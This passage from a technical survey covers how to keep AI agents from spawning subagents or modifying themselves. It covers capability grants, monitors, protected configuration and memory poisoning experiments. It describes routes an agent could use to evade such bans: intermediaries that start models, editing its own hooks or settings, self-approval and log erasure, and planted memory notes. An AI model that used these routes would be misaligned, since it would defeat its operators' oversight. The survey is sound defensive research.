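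A scaffold can limit which files a model reaches by opening the permitted files itself and letting the model choose from a numbered table, much as KeyKOS programs refer to their keys by slot number. If the table had only eight entries, choosing file 9 would have no effect. The list of tools already works roughly this way, because a call to spawn starts nothing when the scaffold has no such tool. A numbered table cannot replace the text of a shell command, though, so the shell needs its own confinement.

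The separation of capabilities from data fails inside the model's context, where any file, web page or note from an earlier session may contain a working credential. The model might also reproduce a credential that appeared in its training data. These credentials would be useless if every service accepted only guarded capabilities, but model companies accept strings as credentials.

The proofs also hold only if the graph includes everything that matters. Miller and Shapiro treat the outside world as a set of devices whose outside connections the model does not cover. Web-fetch is such a device. A person who reads a message the agent sends through it might start another agent, and no analysis of the operator's machine can exclude that. The operator can close this route only by removing the device or restricting what the agent may send through it.

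Most agents also run on Linux or another large operating system, for which nobody has a proof like seL4's. An operator can build the same access graph there with containers and a gateway, but enforcing it depends on a kernel far too large to verify in the same way.

The example agent as a whole would fail the strict version of the KeyKOS test, because its connection to the hosting company is a hole that the operator has to authorize. The shell and the tests do not need that connection. If they run separately from the scaffold, as in the second layout Anthropic uses for its hosted agents, the operator can require them to have no holes except a way to return results to the scaffold.

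## Delegation: passing authority on and causing others to act

An operator who allows subagents must decide what each one may do and whether it may start others. Capability systems settle both questions with attenuation, the rule that a program may pass on a right only in equal or narrower form. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built several systems that apply this rule to agents. Attenuation works well for subagents that the operator's own software starts but does much less to stop an agent from asking another service to run a model.

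### Grants that narrow at every step

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give a very explicit version of the rule. Their system, DelegateGuard, is a reference monitor for agents that hand work to one another. It keeps a grant for each agent, with seven fields:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is the grant's purpose. L is the set of labels of the data the agent may handle, O is the set of operations it may perform, and S is the set of destinations to which it may send data. The delegation depth d is how many further layers of agents may follow, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

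An agent can obtain a grant for a subagent only if all of these hold:

```
purpose(child)       lies within   purpose(parent)
labels(child)        ⊆             labels(parent)
operations(child)    ⊆             operations(parent)
destinations(child)  ⊆             destinations(parent)
depth(child)         <             depth(parent)
```

The parent's grant must also be active and have a depth above zero. The first four fields may stay the same from parent to child, but the depth must fall with each delegation, so no chain can have more than d subagents below the root.

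Suppose the operator of the example agent allows one layer of reviewers and sets the root depth to 1. Purposes work like folder paths, so "fix-test/review" lies within "fix-test".

| | Main agent | Reviewer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requests the grant | The operator's trusted software | The main agent | The reviewer |
| Purpose | fix-test | fix-test/review | fix-test/review/verify |
| Data | Source code, test logs | Source code | Source code |
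| Operations | Read, write, send, delegate | Read, send, delegate | Read, send |
| Destinations | Project folder, review file, user | Review file | Review file |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | Would have to be below 0 |
| Decision | Issued | Issued | Refused |

The reviewer requests no authority for the verifier beyond its own, but the monitor still refuses because the reviewer's depth is 0. The monitor refuses at a definite step in a single run, before the verifier exists, so the depth rule is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. A root grant with depth 0 bans all spawning that passes through the monitor.

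As in the agent products, a depth limit does not cap the number of reviewers, so the operator still needs to count them across the whole session. The grant also prevents a reviewer from having access that the main agent lacks, which a depth limit alone does not do.

Revoking a grant also disables every grant below it. This matters for queued agents, since a subagent may start work after the user has cancelled the task. DelegateGuard checks the whole chain at each action and blocks it if any grant in the chain is no longer active.

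### How DelegateGuard performed

A trusted program called the adapter turns the user's task into the root grant. After that, the models only propose actions. For each proposal, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant it is using, that the purpose, operation, data labels and destination fall within that grant, and that the chain is active. Each check takes one or two microseconds.

Tran-Truong and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. Any agent may therefore propose anything, but nobody can forge a grant, alter the monitor or bypass it. They study three failures: an agent sends data to a forbidden destination, gives a subagent more authority than it has, or acts after its grant has ended.

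The basic test combines each of these three failures with each of the three places for planting instructions and each of five office workflows, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching harmless actions. As the paper acknowledges, this shows only that the code follows its rules, because any correct monitor would block an action the grant does not cover. The same applies to the monitor's error-free run over 517,401 emails from the Enron archive.

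The tests with real models show why the monitor is needed. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor stopped every one. These are small models, and stronger ones would probably resist more often. In a longer test, agents running on Qwen exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without a monitor and in 9 with DelegateGuard, all of them code review workflows.

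A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the agent already had. The table compares DelegateGuard with no defence and with three simpler defences. Its last two columns come from 450 runs of complete workflows.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless actions blocked, out of 5 | Attacked workflows that leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 73% | 100% |
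| Fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which labels may go where | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Scan of outgoing content for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

On these measures DelegateGuard does no better than a fixed list of destinations. It did better in ten further cases, refusing all ten actions that the fixed list allowed. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. This result follows from the design, since a list of destinations does not record cancellations or data labels, but an operator who wants to stop a whole tree of agents needs that record.

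### What attenuation proves, and Proposition 1

The guarantee behind these results follows by a short induction. Trusted software issues the root grant, each later grant is no wider than its parent, and the monitor allows an action only under an active chain of grants. So every action that moves data traces back to the user's task, and no subagent at any depth can use an operation or destination that the root grant doesn't allow.

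The guarantee depends on the root grant being correct. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor fixed and introduced errors into the adapter. Allowing one unnecessary outside destination let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. Extra delegation depth let none succeed, but the test did not count an extra subagent with equal or narrower rights as an attack. An adapter that issues a delegation depth of 1 instead of 0 lifts an operator's spawn ban even if none of these attacks succeeds.

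All the remaining leaks went through the code review workflow, where the agent's legitimate output is a public comment. Proposition 1 in the paper explains why. It covers any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain, and ignores the content and amount of data. If an authorized destination is visible to outsiders, such a monitor permits some run that delivers a secret through it.

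The proof takes a harmless message that the monitor allows and replaces its text with the secret. Nothing the monitor examines has changed, so it allows the second message too, and an outsider reads the secret. The paper states the result for arbitrary secrets, which requires the secret to have the same labels as the harmless message. If agents could not change labels, the monitor would still block data the grant does not cover, so the proposition would apply only to data the agent was allowed to send to that destination.

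Further tests fit the proposition. In three more workflows with visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. None did when the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal. They recommend also checking the content sent to visible destinations, although the content scan in their comparison blocked four of five harmless actions.

The same argument applies to spawning, with "the recipient can start an agent" in place of "an outsider can read it". A monitor that does not inspect message content cannot distinguish a bug report from a request to take over part of the job. If a permitted destination runs models on request, no setting of the grant's purpose, operations or depth can enforce the broad spawn ban there.

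### AgentCap

DelegateGuard issues one grant for a whole subtask, whereas AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, *AGENTCAP*, 2026) issues a short-lived signed token for each approved request. Each token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, declared intent, expiry time and call budget. In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the token before forwarding the request.

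Before issuing a token, AgentCap checks, among other things, that the agent has completed the required earlier steps and does not already hold a token that the policy forbids combining with the new one. It also checks where important arguments came from. If the recipient of a payment appears in a document that the agent read but not in the user's request or other trusted data, AgentCap refuses the payment. The declared intent is a weaker check because the model supplies it. An agent that used a test run to delegate work could truthfully declare that it was running tests.

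When an agent passes a token to a subagent, the action and resource stay the same, the budget and lifetime may not grow, and the remaining delegation depth must fall. Each agent in the chain signs its own step. The gateway checks every signature back to the original token, which takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three. The budget rule compares each child with its parent separately, so it does not by itself limit the children's combined budget. An operator who wants to cap the total needs something like the tree of meters in KeyKOS.

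Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the parts of the system in five scenarios:

1. Scoping: the agent received the four permissions its task needed instead of all eight that it would otherwise have had, and every legitimate action still worked.
2. Planted instructions: AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls. An agent with standing rights made all three, and a version with only expiry times and budgets allowed eight calls before the budget ran out.
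3. Delegation: subagents tried to obtain more authority than their parents had given them.
4. Forbidden combinations: AgentCap blocked both pairs of permissions that the policy ruled out.
5. Confused deputy: agents tried to use authority that belonged to an unrelated session. Across this scenario and the third, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts.

They also ran two public benchmarks of planted instructions, AgentDojo with 949 attacks and InjecAgent with 1,054.

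| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Each figure comes from a single run. Without any attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the model to write certain text, which a monitor of tool calls does not cover. Others used tool-call arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from a source that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

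For a spawn ban, the scenarios are better evidence than the benchmarks, which measure whether an attacker can misuse tools such as payments and email. The delegation results hold within one session under one policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between agents with different owners to future work.

### Progent, CaMeL, tracked capabilities and SAGA

Both systems need someone to write a policy in advance. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write it. The policy lists the permitted tools and argument values for the current task, and the model may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. An operator could leave the spawn tool out of the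 first policy and have a person decide on any proposal to add it. This comes close to the explicit human approval that the Beijing statement requires.

Only 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% even when every request was approved automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the policies. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison on GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% under AgentCap, because Progent's generated policies often ruled out argument values that the task turned out to need.

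CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later cannot change which steps run. A web page, for example, could not add a step that spawns a subagent. The original plan could still include such a step, so the operator would have to check the plan against the ban. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces the number of tasks the agent completes.

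In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) check what an agent's code can do before it runs. Their agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one by one. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses and rejects code that uses any it wasn't given. An agent can give a subagent a subset of its own capabilities, and the compiler limits the subagent's code to that subset, although the researchers have not yet tested this with several agents. On a standard set of software repair tasks, one model solved 41.7% by writing these checked programs and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

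The compiler cannot check external programs that the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as sbt, which builds and tests Scala projects. But sbt runs the project's own code, which a coding agent has usually just edited. A spawn ban therefore also needs a sandbox, which Odersky and colleagues advise adding.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) governs contact between agents that belong to different people. Each user registers agents with a central service and lists who may contact them and how often. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the service and exchanges it for a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. In the paper's tests, this added less than 0.6% to the time of the fastest task.

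SAGA addresses self-copying directly. Only a verified human can register an agent, so an agent's copy of itself cannot get its own identity. The copy can use its parent's keys and tokens, within the parent's limits, but loses access when the user deactivates the parent. SAGA therefore limits what a copy can do to other registered agents but does not prevent the copy from running.

### Permission without authority, and the reverse

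In all of these systems, an agent that wants a subagent has to request it from software that applies the operator's rules. An agent may also get a model to work for it by calling a service that has its own model access, such as the bug reporter that starts a subagent to investigate a failed test. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent then has the authority to spawn without the permission. A grant with depth 0 removes the permission, but it removes the authority only if none of the services the agent can call will start a subagent for it.

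A service can accidentally lend its authority to users who were never meant to have it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there, and the same folder held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to write to that folder named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

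Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own right to the system folder. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. In the capability solution, the user gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability to the billing file cannot direct output there.

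The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra right. A later change can also make an agent's tools unsafe. For example, a search tool that was harmless when the operator approved it becomes a way to delegate work once an update adds a model to it.

A scaffold can also be a confused deputy if it treats the model's choice of arguments as sufficient authority. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payment company Stripe. All three let the programmer choose which tools or actions an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the values in a call, such as the account that receives a payment, are authorized.

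For spawning, the risky values are the names of jobs. Suppose the example agent has a tool that starts any job on the build system. A scaffold that checks only the tool's name and the argument's type would allow a job called "review-agent" as well as one called "unit-tests". The operator can close this gap with a list of permitted jobs that the model cannot change. Mellafe Zuvic built a check of this kind for payments and other tools. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could adapt to its refusals.

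Capabilities solve less of the problem when a service is designed to run a model. The Tymshare compiler was never supposed to write to the billing file, but a service that answers bug reports by starting an agent is working as intended and uses its own credential. An attenuated grant limits only the authority that the caller passes on, so the operator has to control the service itself or the calling agent's access to it.

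### Which intermediaries can start a model

An agent banned from spawning subagents could evade the ban by asking an intermediary to spawn them. Any one of three conditions prevents this: the intermediary is confined as tightly as the agent, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires; it receives the agent's restrictions with each request and enforces them; or the agent cannot reach it, directly or indirectly.

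| Intermediary | Confined too | Enforces the caller's restrictions | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server with a model inside | If the operator runs it and cuts off its access to models | If it gets its model only through the operator's gateway | If the operator leaves the tool out |
| Another owner's agent | Only by its owner | Only if its owner cooperates | If the operator blocks every route to it |
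| Scheduler or build system | If its jobs run in a sandbox like the agent's | If each job has the rights of whoever caused it | If the agent cannot create jobs or edit what they run |
| Person | No | Only by following instructions | Only if nobody who might act on the agent's output sees it |

**Tool servers.** Many scaffolds connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Some of these servers use models themselves. MCP's sampling feature lets a server send its model request to the scaffold's side, which makes the call. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), the scaffold's side then keeps control over model access and permissions, and the server needs no key of its own. The operator can count these calls at the gateway and refuse them.

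The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol deprecates sampling, though it will remain in the specification for at least another year. The protocol's guide *Sampling* tells programmers to have the server call a model company directly with their own key. This makes a spawn ban harder to enforce, because a server run by someone else can follow this advice and use models that never appear in the operator's records. A server that the operator runs can still get its credential from the gateway, with a separate identity and quota.

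A tool server can also contain a complete agent. OpenAI documents how to run Codex as an MCP server with two tools, one that starts a conversation with Codex and one that continues it. Both look like any other tool to the calling scaffold, so a limit that counts only calls to the scaffold's own spawn tool would miss them. The operator has to check what each server does, and check again when the server changes, because its name and tool list may not reveal that it runs a model.

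**Other people's agents.** The operator cannot confine an agent on a stranger's machine. A request could carry a signed statement that the caller's depth is 0, but the stranger's agent uses its owner's credential and would obey only if its owner cooperated. SAGA's contact lists do not solve this either, because they let the owner of the receiving agent refuse contact, whereas here the caller's operator wants to prevent it. In 2025 Syros and colleagues criticised A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, for having no means of enforcing such policies while agents interact.

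The remaining option is to block access, which an allowlist of network destinations can do for known agents. The list has to exclude any website that forwards messages to an agent or has a built-in assistant. Such a list won't work for an agent that needs open access to the web, so the broad ban is unenforceable for that agent here.

Schedulers and build systems run commands later, under their own accounts, often with more rights than the program that created the job. Some also start agents automatically. For example, GitHub's agentic workflows run agents on software projects, so a change to a project might be enough to start one. An agent with no spawn tool and no way to call a model could then cause spawning by saving its work.

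A sandbox without access to a model prevents this, provided that every job the agent can cause or edit runs inside it. If some jobs need a model, the scheduler can record which agent caused each job and give the job only that agent's rights. A chain of grants like DelegateGuard's suits this well, because a job that starts after the user has cancelled the task no longer has a valid grant. But the job's actions must pass through the monitor, and most schedulers do not work this way today. The simplest option is to deny the agent write access to schedules, build settings and anything that triggers a job, and have a person submit its changes.

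An agent that the operator runs every night is a borderline case. The example agent does not cause it to start, so this is not spawning in the ordinary sense. But if the nightly agent reads the repaired code, text in that code may influence what it does. The operator can reduce this influence by giving the nightly agent a fixed task and few tools.

Someone who reads an agent's report may start another agent, and the operator's software cannot stop them. The operator can route employees' model use through the same gateway as the agent's and tell employees not to start agents at an agent's request. Neither measure applies to a stranger who reads a public comment by the agent. Preventing this entirely would require hiding the agent's work from everyone.

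Whether this breaks a ban depends on what the person understands. The Beijing statement permits copying and improvement that humans explicitly approve and help with, and a person who knowingly starts a second agent has both approved and helped. Someone who approves a change without noticing that it starts an agent has not approved the spawning. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may wrongly approve wider permissions, and Odersky and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation lead people to ignore them. An operator who relies on human approval should therefore ask for it rarely and say in the request when approval will start another agent.

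## Stopping an agent from modifying itself

An agent that can change the settings containing a ban can remove the ban, so a ban on spawning subagents also requires at least a narrow ban on self-modification. The narrow ban protects a list of files, something operating systems have done for decades. A broad ban on self-modification conflicts with memory, because an agent keeps notes so that it can behave differently next time.

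### What determines an agent's later behaviour

The table lists nine layers for an agent like the one in the running example. The timings for settings, skills, subagent definitions and memory are those Anthropic gives for Claude Code.

| Layer | Who can write it | When a change takes effect | Can the operator make it read-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The hosting company | When the company or the operator switches to another version of the model | The operator's machine never holds them |
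| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The scaffold's developer and the operator | Usually at the next start | Yes |
| Scaffold code | The developer, and any program that can write to the installed files | Usually at the next start | Yes |
| Tool definitions | The developer, the operator and the owners of tool servers | At the next request or connection | Yes for local tools, but not for a stranger's server |
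| Permission settings | The organisation, the user, and any program with access to the files | During the session, for most settings | Yes |
| Skill files (instructions for particular jobs) | Users, plugin authors, and the agent if the folder is writable | When the scaffold next loads the skill | Yes |
| Subagent definitions | The same people and programs as for skill files | Usually within seconds | Yes |
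| Stored memory | Mainly the agent | When the agent next reads it, often at the start of a session | Yes, but the agent can then save nothing new |
| Current context | The user, the scaffold, the model, and anyone whose text a tool returns | At the next request | No |

The damage a forbidden change can do depends partly on when it takes effect. If the scaffold loads a file only when it starts, the operator can check the file before the next start. Permission settings leave no time for that check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to permissions and to hooks, the scripts that check tool calls. It can also run a hook whenever it detects a settings change, which an operator could use to raise an alarm.

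### Protecting the files that the scaffold loads

The agent has to read its instructions, skills and tool definitions, but it can repair a failing test without writing to any of them. An operator can therefore protect them like the files of any other program, with three measures:

1. The files belong to an account outside the sandbox, and the agent's tools can at most read them.
2. The scaffold checks a digital signature before it loads a file, and rejects any version the operator has not signed. The signing key also stays outside the sandbox.
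3. Each session starts from a known disk image, so a restart removes any change that got past the first two measures.

The first measure matters most, because an agent that can alter the scaffold can remove the signature check. In the experiments behind *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent inside a virtual machine changed its own code several times. The researchers relied only on controls outside the machine, including a watchdog that restored the containment rules if anything disturbed them.

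Many agents lack this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares OpenClaw-style agents with an operating system, which enforces its limits at a level below the user's programs. In these agents, the model, scaffold core, tools, memory and file access all share one level of trust.

Protecting the scaffold's code also keeps proofs about it valid. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving that a scaffold enforces its rules whatever action the model outputs, and applies the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Such a proof is possible because a scaffold is conventional software, but it covers only one version of the code, so it guarantees nothing if the agent can edit that code.

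The list of protected files should include the record of approvals and the audit log. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports that a list of permitted commands blocked 8 of 74 test attacks on coding agents, and that a sandbox around the commands blocked 18. Without a sandbox around the agent process itself, the agent could approve its own request and erase part of the log. The paper's proposed system holds any write to an agent's hooks until a person reviews it.

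Hooks need this care because attackers already use them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a confirmed case in which malicious software packages installed persistent hooks in the configuration of coding agents and editors.

### Protected configuration in Claude Code

Claude Code accepts subagent definitions from five places. In order of priority, these are the organisation's managed definitions, the command line, the project, the user's own folder and plugins. If two definitions have the same name, Claude Code uses the one with higher priority. A project file named Explore can replace the built-in subagent of that name, which has only read-only tools, but it cannot replace a managed definition named Explore. An operator who relies on a reviewer with fixed tools should therefore define it in the managed definitions.

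Precedence only decides which definition applies when two have the same name, so it does not stop an agent from adding a definition under a new name. The operator can prevent that by making the folders read-only. Anthropic lists a few cases in which a new definition takes effect only after a restart, such as when someone creates the agents folder itself during the session.

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* describes a similar order for settings, with the organisation's managed settings at the top. The organisation can keep these on a server or in a device profile, out of the agent's reach. If they come from a server, Claude Code keeps a local copy that it can apply at startup, so that copy needs protection too. Anthropic's *managed settings* warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy. Requiring a minimum version stops an outdated copy of Claude Code from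 starting but does not end one that is already running. An operator who tightens a ban should therefore restart every session.

Claude Code also has a list of protected paths, described in Anthropic's *permission modes*. The list covers most of Claude's configuration folder, the local copy of managed settings, and files that other programs run automatically, such as shell start-up scripts. A user's allow rule cannot approve a write to these paths in advance, because Claude Code checks the path before the rule. Depending on the mode, it then asks the user or has a second model review the write.

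The protection has gaps that an operator can close. One permission mode skips the prompts even for protected paths, but administrators can disable it. The list of protected paths also omits the project's top-level CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code rereads after it condenses a long conversation, but the operator can mount that file read-only. Even with these fixes, the sandbox should enforce the whole list to cover programs started from the shell.

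### Why memory and context resist a total ban

Markdown files in Claude Code's memory folders are exempt from the protected-path rule, unless the user starts the session in a restricted mode. Claude Code's automatic memory, which is on by default in local sessions, needs this exemption to work. Claude uses it to save notes about the user, the project, useful outside sources, and corrections the user has made. A saved correction is useful only if it changes what Claude does next time. The scaffold puts up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index into the context at the start of every conversation.

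Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces permission rules regardless of what the model reads. A stored note that subagents are allowed therefore does not restore a missing spawn tool. However, the model may treat any stored text as an instruction to take actions that its permissions already allow.

When two Claude Code settings conflict, the higher-level one takes precedence. Instruction files work differently, because Claude Code joins them into one text. If two of them contradict each other, Anthropic says Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". An organisation can install a central CLAUDE.md that the agent cannot edit, but if another file contradicts it, Claude may follow that file instead.

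Many operating systems enforce a rule, often written W^X, that a program may write to a page of memory or execute it, but not both. An attacker who gets data into a writable page therefore cannot run that data as code. An operator can apply the same idea to an agent's files by having the scaffold load instructions only from files the agent cannot write to.

The comparison with W^X fails once the text reaches the model. A processor fetches instructions and reads data in separate operations, so the hardware can refuse to fetch an instruction from a writable page. A model takes in all text in the same way, so an old note that the agent opens with file-read can steer it whether or not the scaffold labels the note an instruction. The model is closer to an interpreter, which reads a script as data and then carries it out, and W^X does not restrain interpreters either.

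The current context is even harder to freeze, because the scaffold adds to it at every step. The model also rewrites part of the context whenever the scaffold prompts it to summarise a long conversation. The summary can omit an instruction that the user gave only in conversation, so limits on the agent belong in the permission settings.

An operator can still limit the harm. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an attack through memory needs the store to accept a write, the agent to retrieve it later, and the agent to have authority to take a consequential action. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack.

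Blocking retrieval does not always stop an attack that plants content in an agent's memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports a test in which removing the tool for recalling stored facts worked for eight of nine models. The test did not measure how well the agents then did work that needs recall. One model that had resisted the attack with the tool carried it out without the tool, because it could find the planted content in another store. The paper concludes that a defence has to clear all memory or check the content of every stored fact.

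### Agent libOS limits what a changed agent can do

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a scaffold that lets agents change a great deal about themselves but restricts their authority. They can load skills, write new tools, save and restore their state, build start-up images for other agents, start child agents and use newly registered remote services. The central rule is that none of these changes may by itself widen the agent's rights over anything that already exists.

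The rule separates the actions the model can see from the actions the agent may carry out. Before each operation, Agent libOS checks six conditions:

```
the agent's process is live
AND it holds a capability for this operation on this resource
AND the operation is within the ceiling set for the task
AND a fixed policy or a person allows it
AND the budget covers it
AND it goes through one of the system's defined operations
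```

All six must hold, so a person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability. If the operation sends data out, a separate check compares the labels on the data with what the destination is allowed to receive.

Suppose the example agent writes a tool that runs the tests and uploads the log to a website. Agent libOS lets the agent register the tool, but the tool's code must request each operation from Agent libOS, which applies the same checks it applies to the agent. If the agent has no capability to contact that website, the upload fails. A child agent gets only reduced rights, and restoring an old checkpoint does not bring back rights the operator has since revoked. The agent still gets rights over new objects it creates, and the operator can deliberately grant more.

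Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, including attempts to gain rights through new skills, tools, images and child agents. The table compares the full system with three simple designs and with two versions that each lack one protection.

| Version | Safe tasks, out of 33 | Unauthorized effects | Permitted actions wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
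| Direct tool calls | 13 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tool calls with a confirmation step | 13 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed categories of allowed tools | 13 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| No separation between agents' memory | 31 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| No attenuation for child agents | 32 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

Removing the approval step from the full system caused no unauthorized effects in these tasks, probably because the other checks already blocked them. The checks worked as designed on the cases Zhang prepared. The results are weak evidence of how the checks would perform against a model that searches for gaps, because no model chose the actions and the three simple designs leave out protections on purpose.

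Zhang also ran 12 trials with a real model, on code maintenance, a customer website, research and data analysis. The agent completed the task safely in all 12. In another 15 pairs of runs, the agent saw every tool at once in one run and loaded tools through skills as needed in the other. It got 13 of 15 runs fully right with each method. Loading tools on demand cut the average input from about 104,000 to 71,000 tokens but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6.

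Agent libOS runs as an ordinary Python program, and Zhang says that it is not a kernel sandbox. A shell command that it permits can use the host account's rights without going through Agent libOS's checks, so the example agent's shell would still need a sandbox. Agent libOS also does not stop planted text from changing the agent's plans. An agent could use the rights it already has to do its job badly or to do a different job.

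### Checking what goes into memory

Few agent systems check what they store. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) surveys 12 defences for agents and finds that 11 control tool calls but none explicitly protects stored state. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited the agent toolkits LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI Agents SDK for six kinds of protection. None had any of the six switched on by default, and none offered a check on memory writes even as an option, though OpenAI's toolkit had no built-in memory to check.

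Hossain and colleagues then built a simulated welfare agent with LangChain. The agent approved claims from households with an income below $40,000 and more than two members. At the 11th of 40 claims, they added a false policy note to its memory with an instruction to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000. With the small model Qwen-2.5 3B, the agent wrongly denied 88.9% of eligible Region B applicants. Larger models also followed the note, as did models applying a more complex rule with five conditions.

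| Model and rule | Accuracy with no attack | With the false note | With the note and a validator | Targeted decisions changed, without → with the validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B, two conditions | 90.8% | 55.8% | 96.7% | 100% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, two conditions | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% → 0% |
| GPT-4o, two conditions | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, five conditions | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% → 0% |
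| GPT-4o-mini, five conditions | 92.5% | 90% | 90% | 100% → 16.7% |

The samples were small, with 40 claims per run under the simple rule and 80 under the complex one. The Qwen figures are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. Even so, the note changed every targeted decision in every model. With GPT-4o-mini, wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5% while overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss the change.

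The validator in the table is the first of two defences, neither of which uses a model. It checks each write to memory before the agent stores it. If the write comes from outside, the validator rejects text that resembles a policy override and anything that is not in a set data format. It then rejects any write, whatever its source, that resembles an instruction to deny a particular group. The check takes about 0.016 milliseconds.

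The second defence is a gate on tool calls. It allows only listed tools, limits how often the agent calls them, and checks which file a path actually refers to before allowing access. All 100 attempts to read forbidden files, contact unauthorized services or change restricted files succeeded without the gate, and none succeeded with it. The gate added about 0.129 milliseconds per call.

The gate is the stronger defence because it checks whether a tool is on a list, which does not depend on wording. The validator looks for phrases typical of the attack in the experiment, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that other wording could defeat it. They also offer a proof that the two defences together prevent a single false write from causing a lasting violation, but it assumes that the validator rejects every harmful write, which is the difficult part.

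The validator is also less useful for enforcing a self-modification ban than for protecting against outsiders, because it applies its strictest checks only to writes labelled as external. A note from the agent telling itself to skip the slow tests would pass, since it does not mention any group of people. An operator could close much of this gap by treating writes of unknown origin as external and limiting the agent's own notes to fixed fields, such as the command that runs the tests and the services the tests need. The scaffold could then check these values against a list, but the agent could no longer save unforeseen observations.

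### A workable ban

A ban that software can enforce has to give up the aim of freezing the agent's behaviour. It can protect the agent's limits instead, with three rules:

1. The agent may not write to named layers: the weights, the system prompt, the scaffold code, the permission settings and hooks, and the records of approvals and actions. Tool definitions, skill files and subagent definitions belong on this list too, unless the operator deliberately leaves them open.
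2. In any layer left open, no change may widen the agent's rights. The scaffold either compares the rights before and after the change, as Progent does with its policies, or checks every operation against rights that the change cannot affect, as Agent libOS does.
3. Memory has a fixed lifetime, and the operator can delete all of it at once.

A monitor can enforce the first two rules because each violation is visible at a specific step, when the agent tries to write to a protected file or use a permission it does not have. Enforcing the third rule requires only a clock and a program outside the sandbox that deletes the files.

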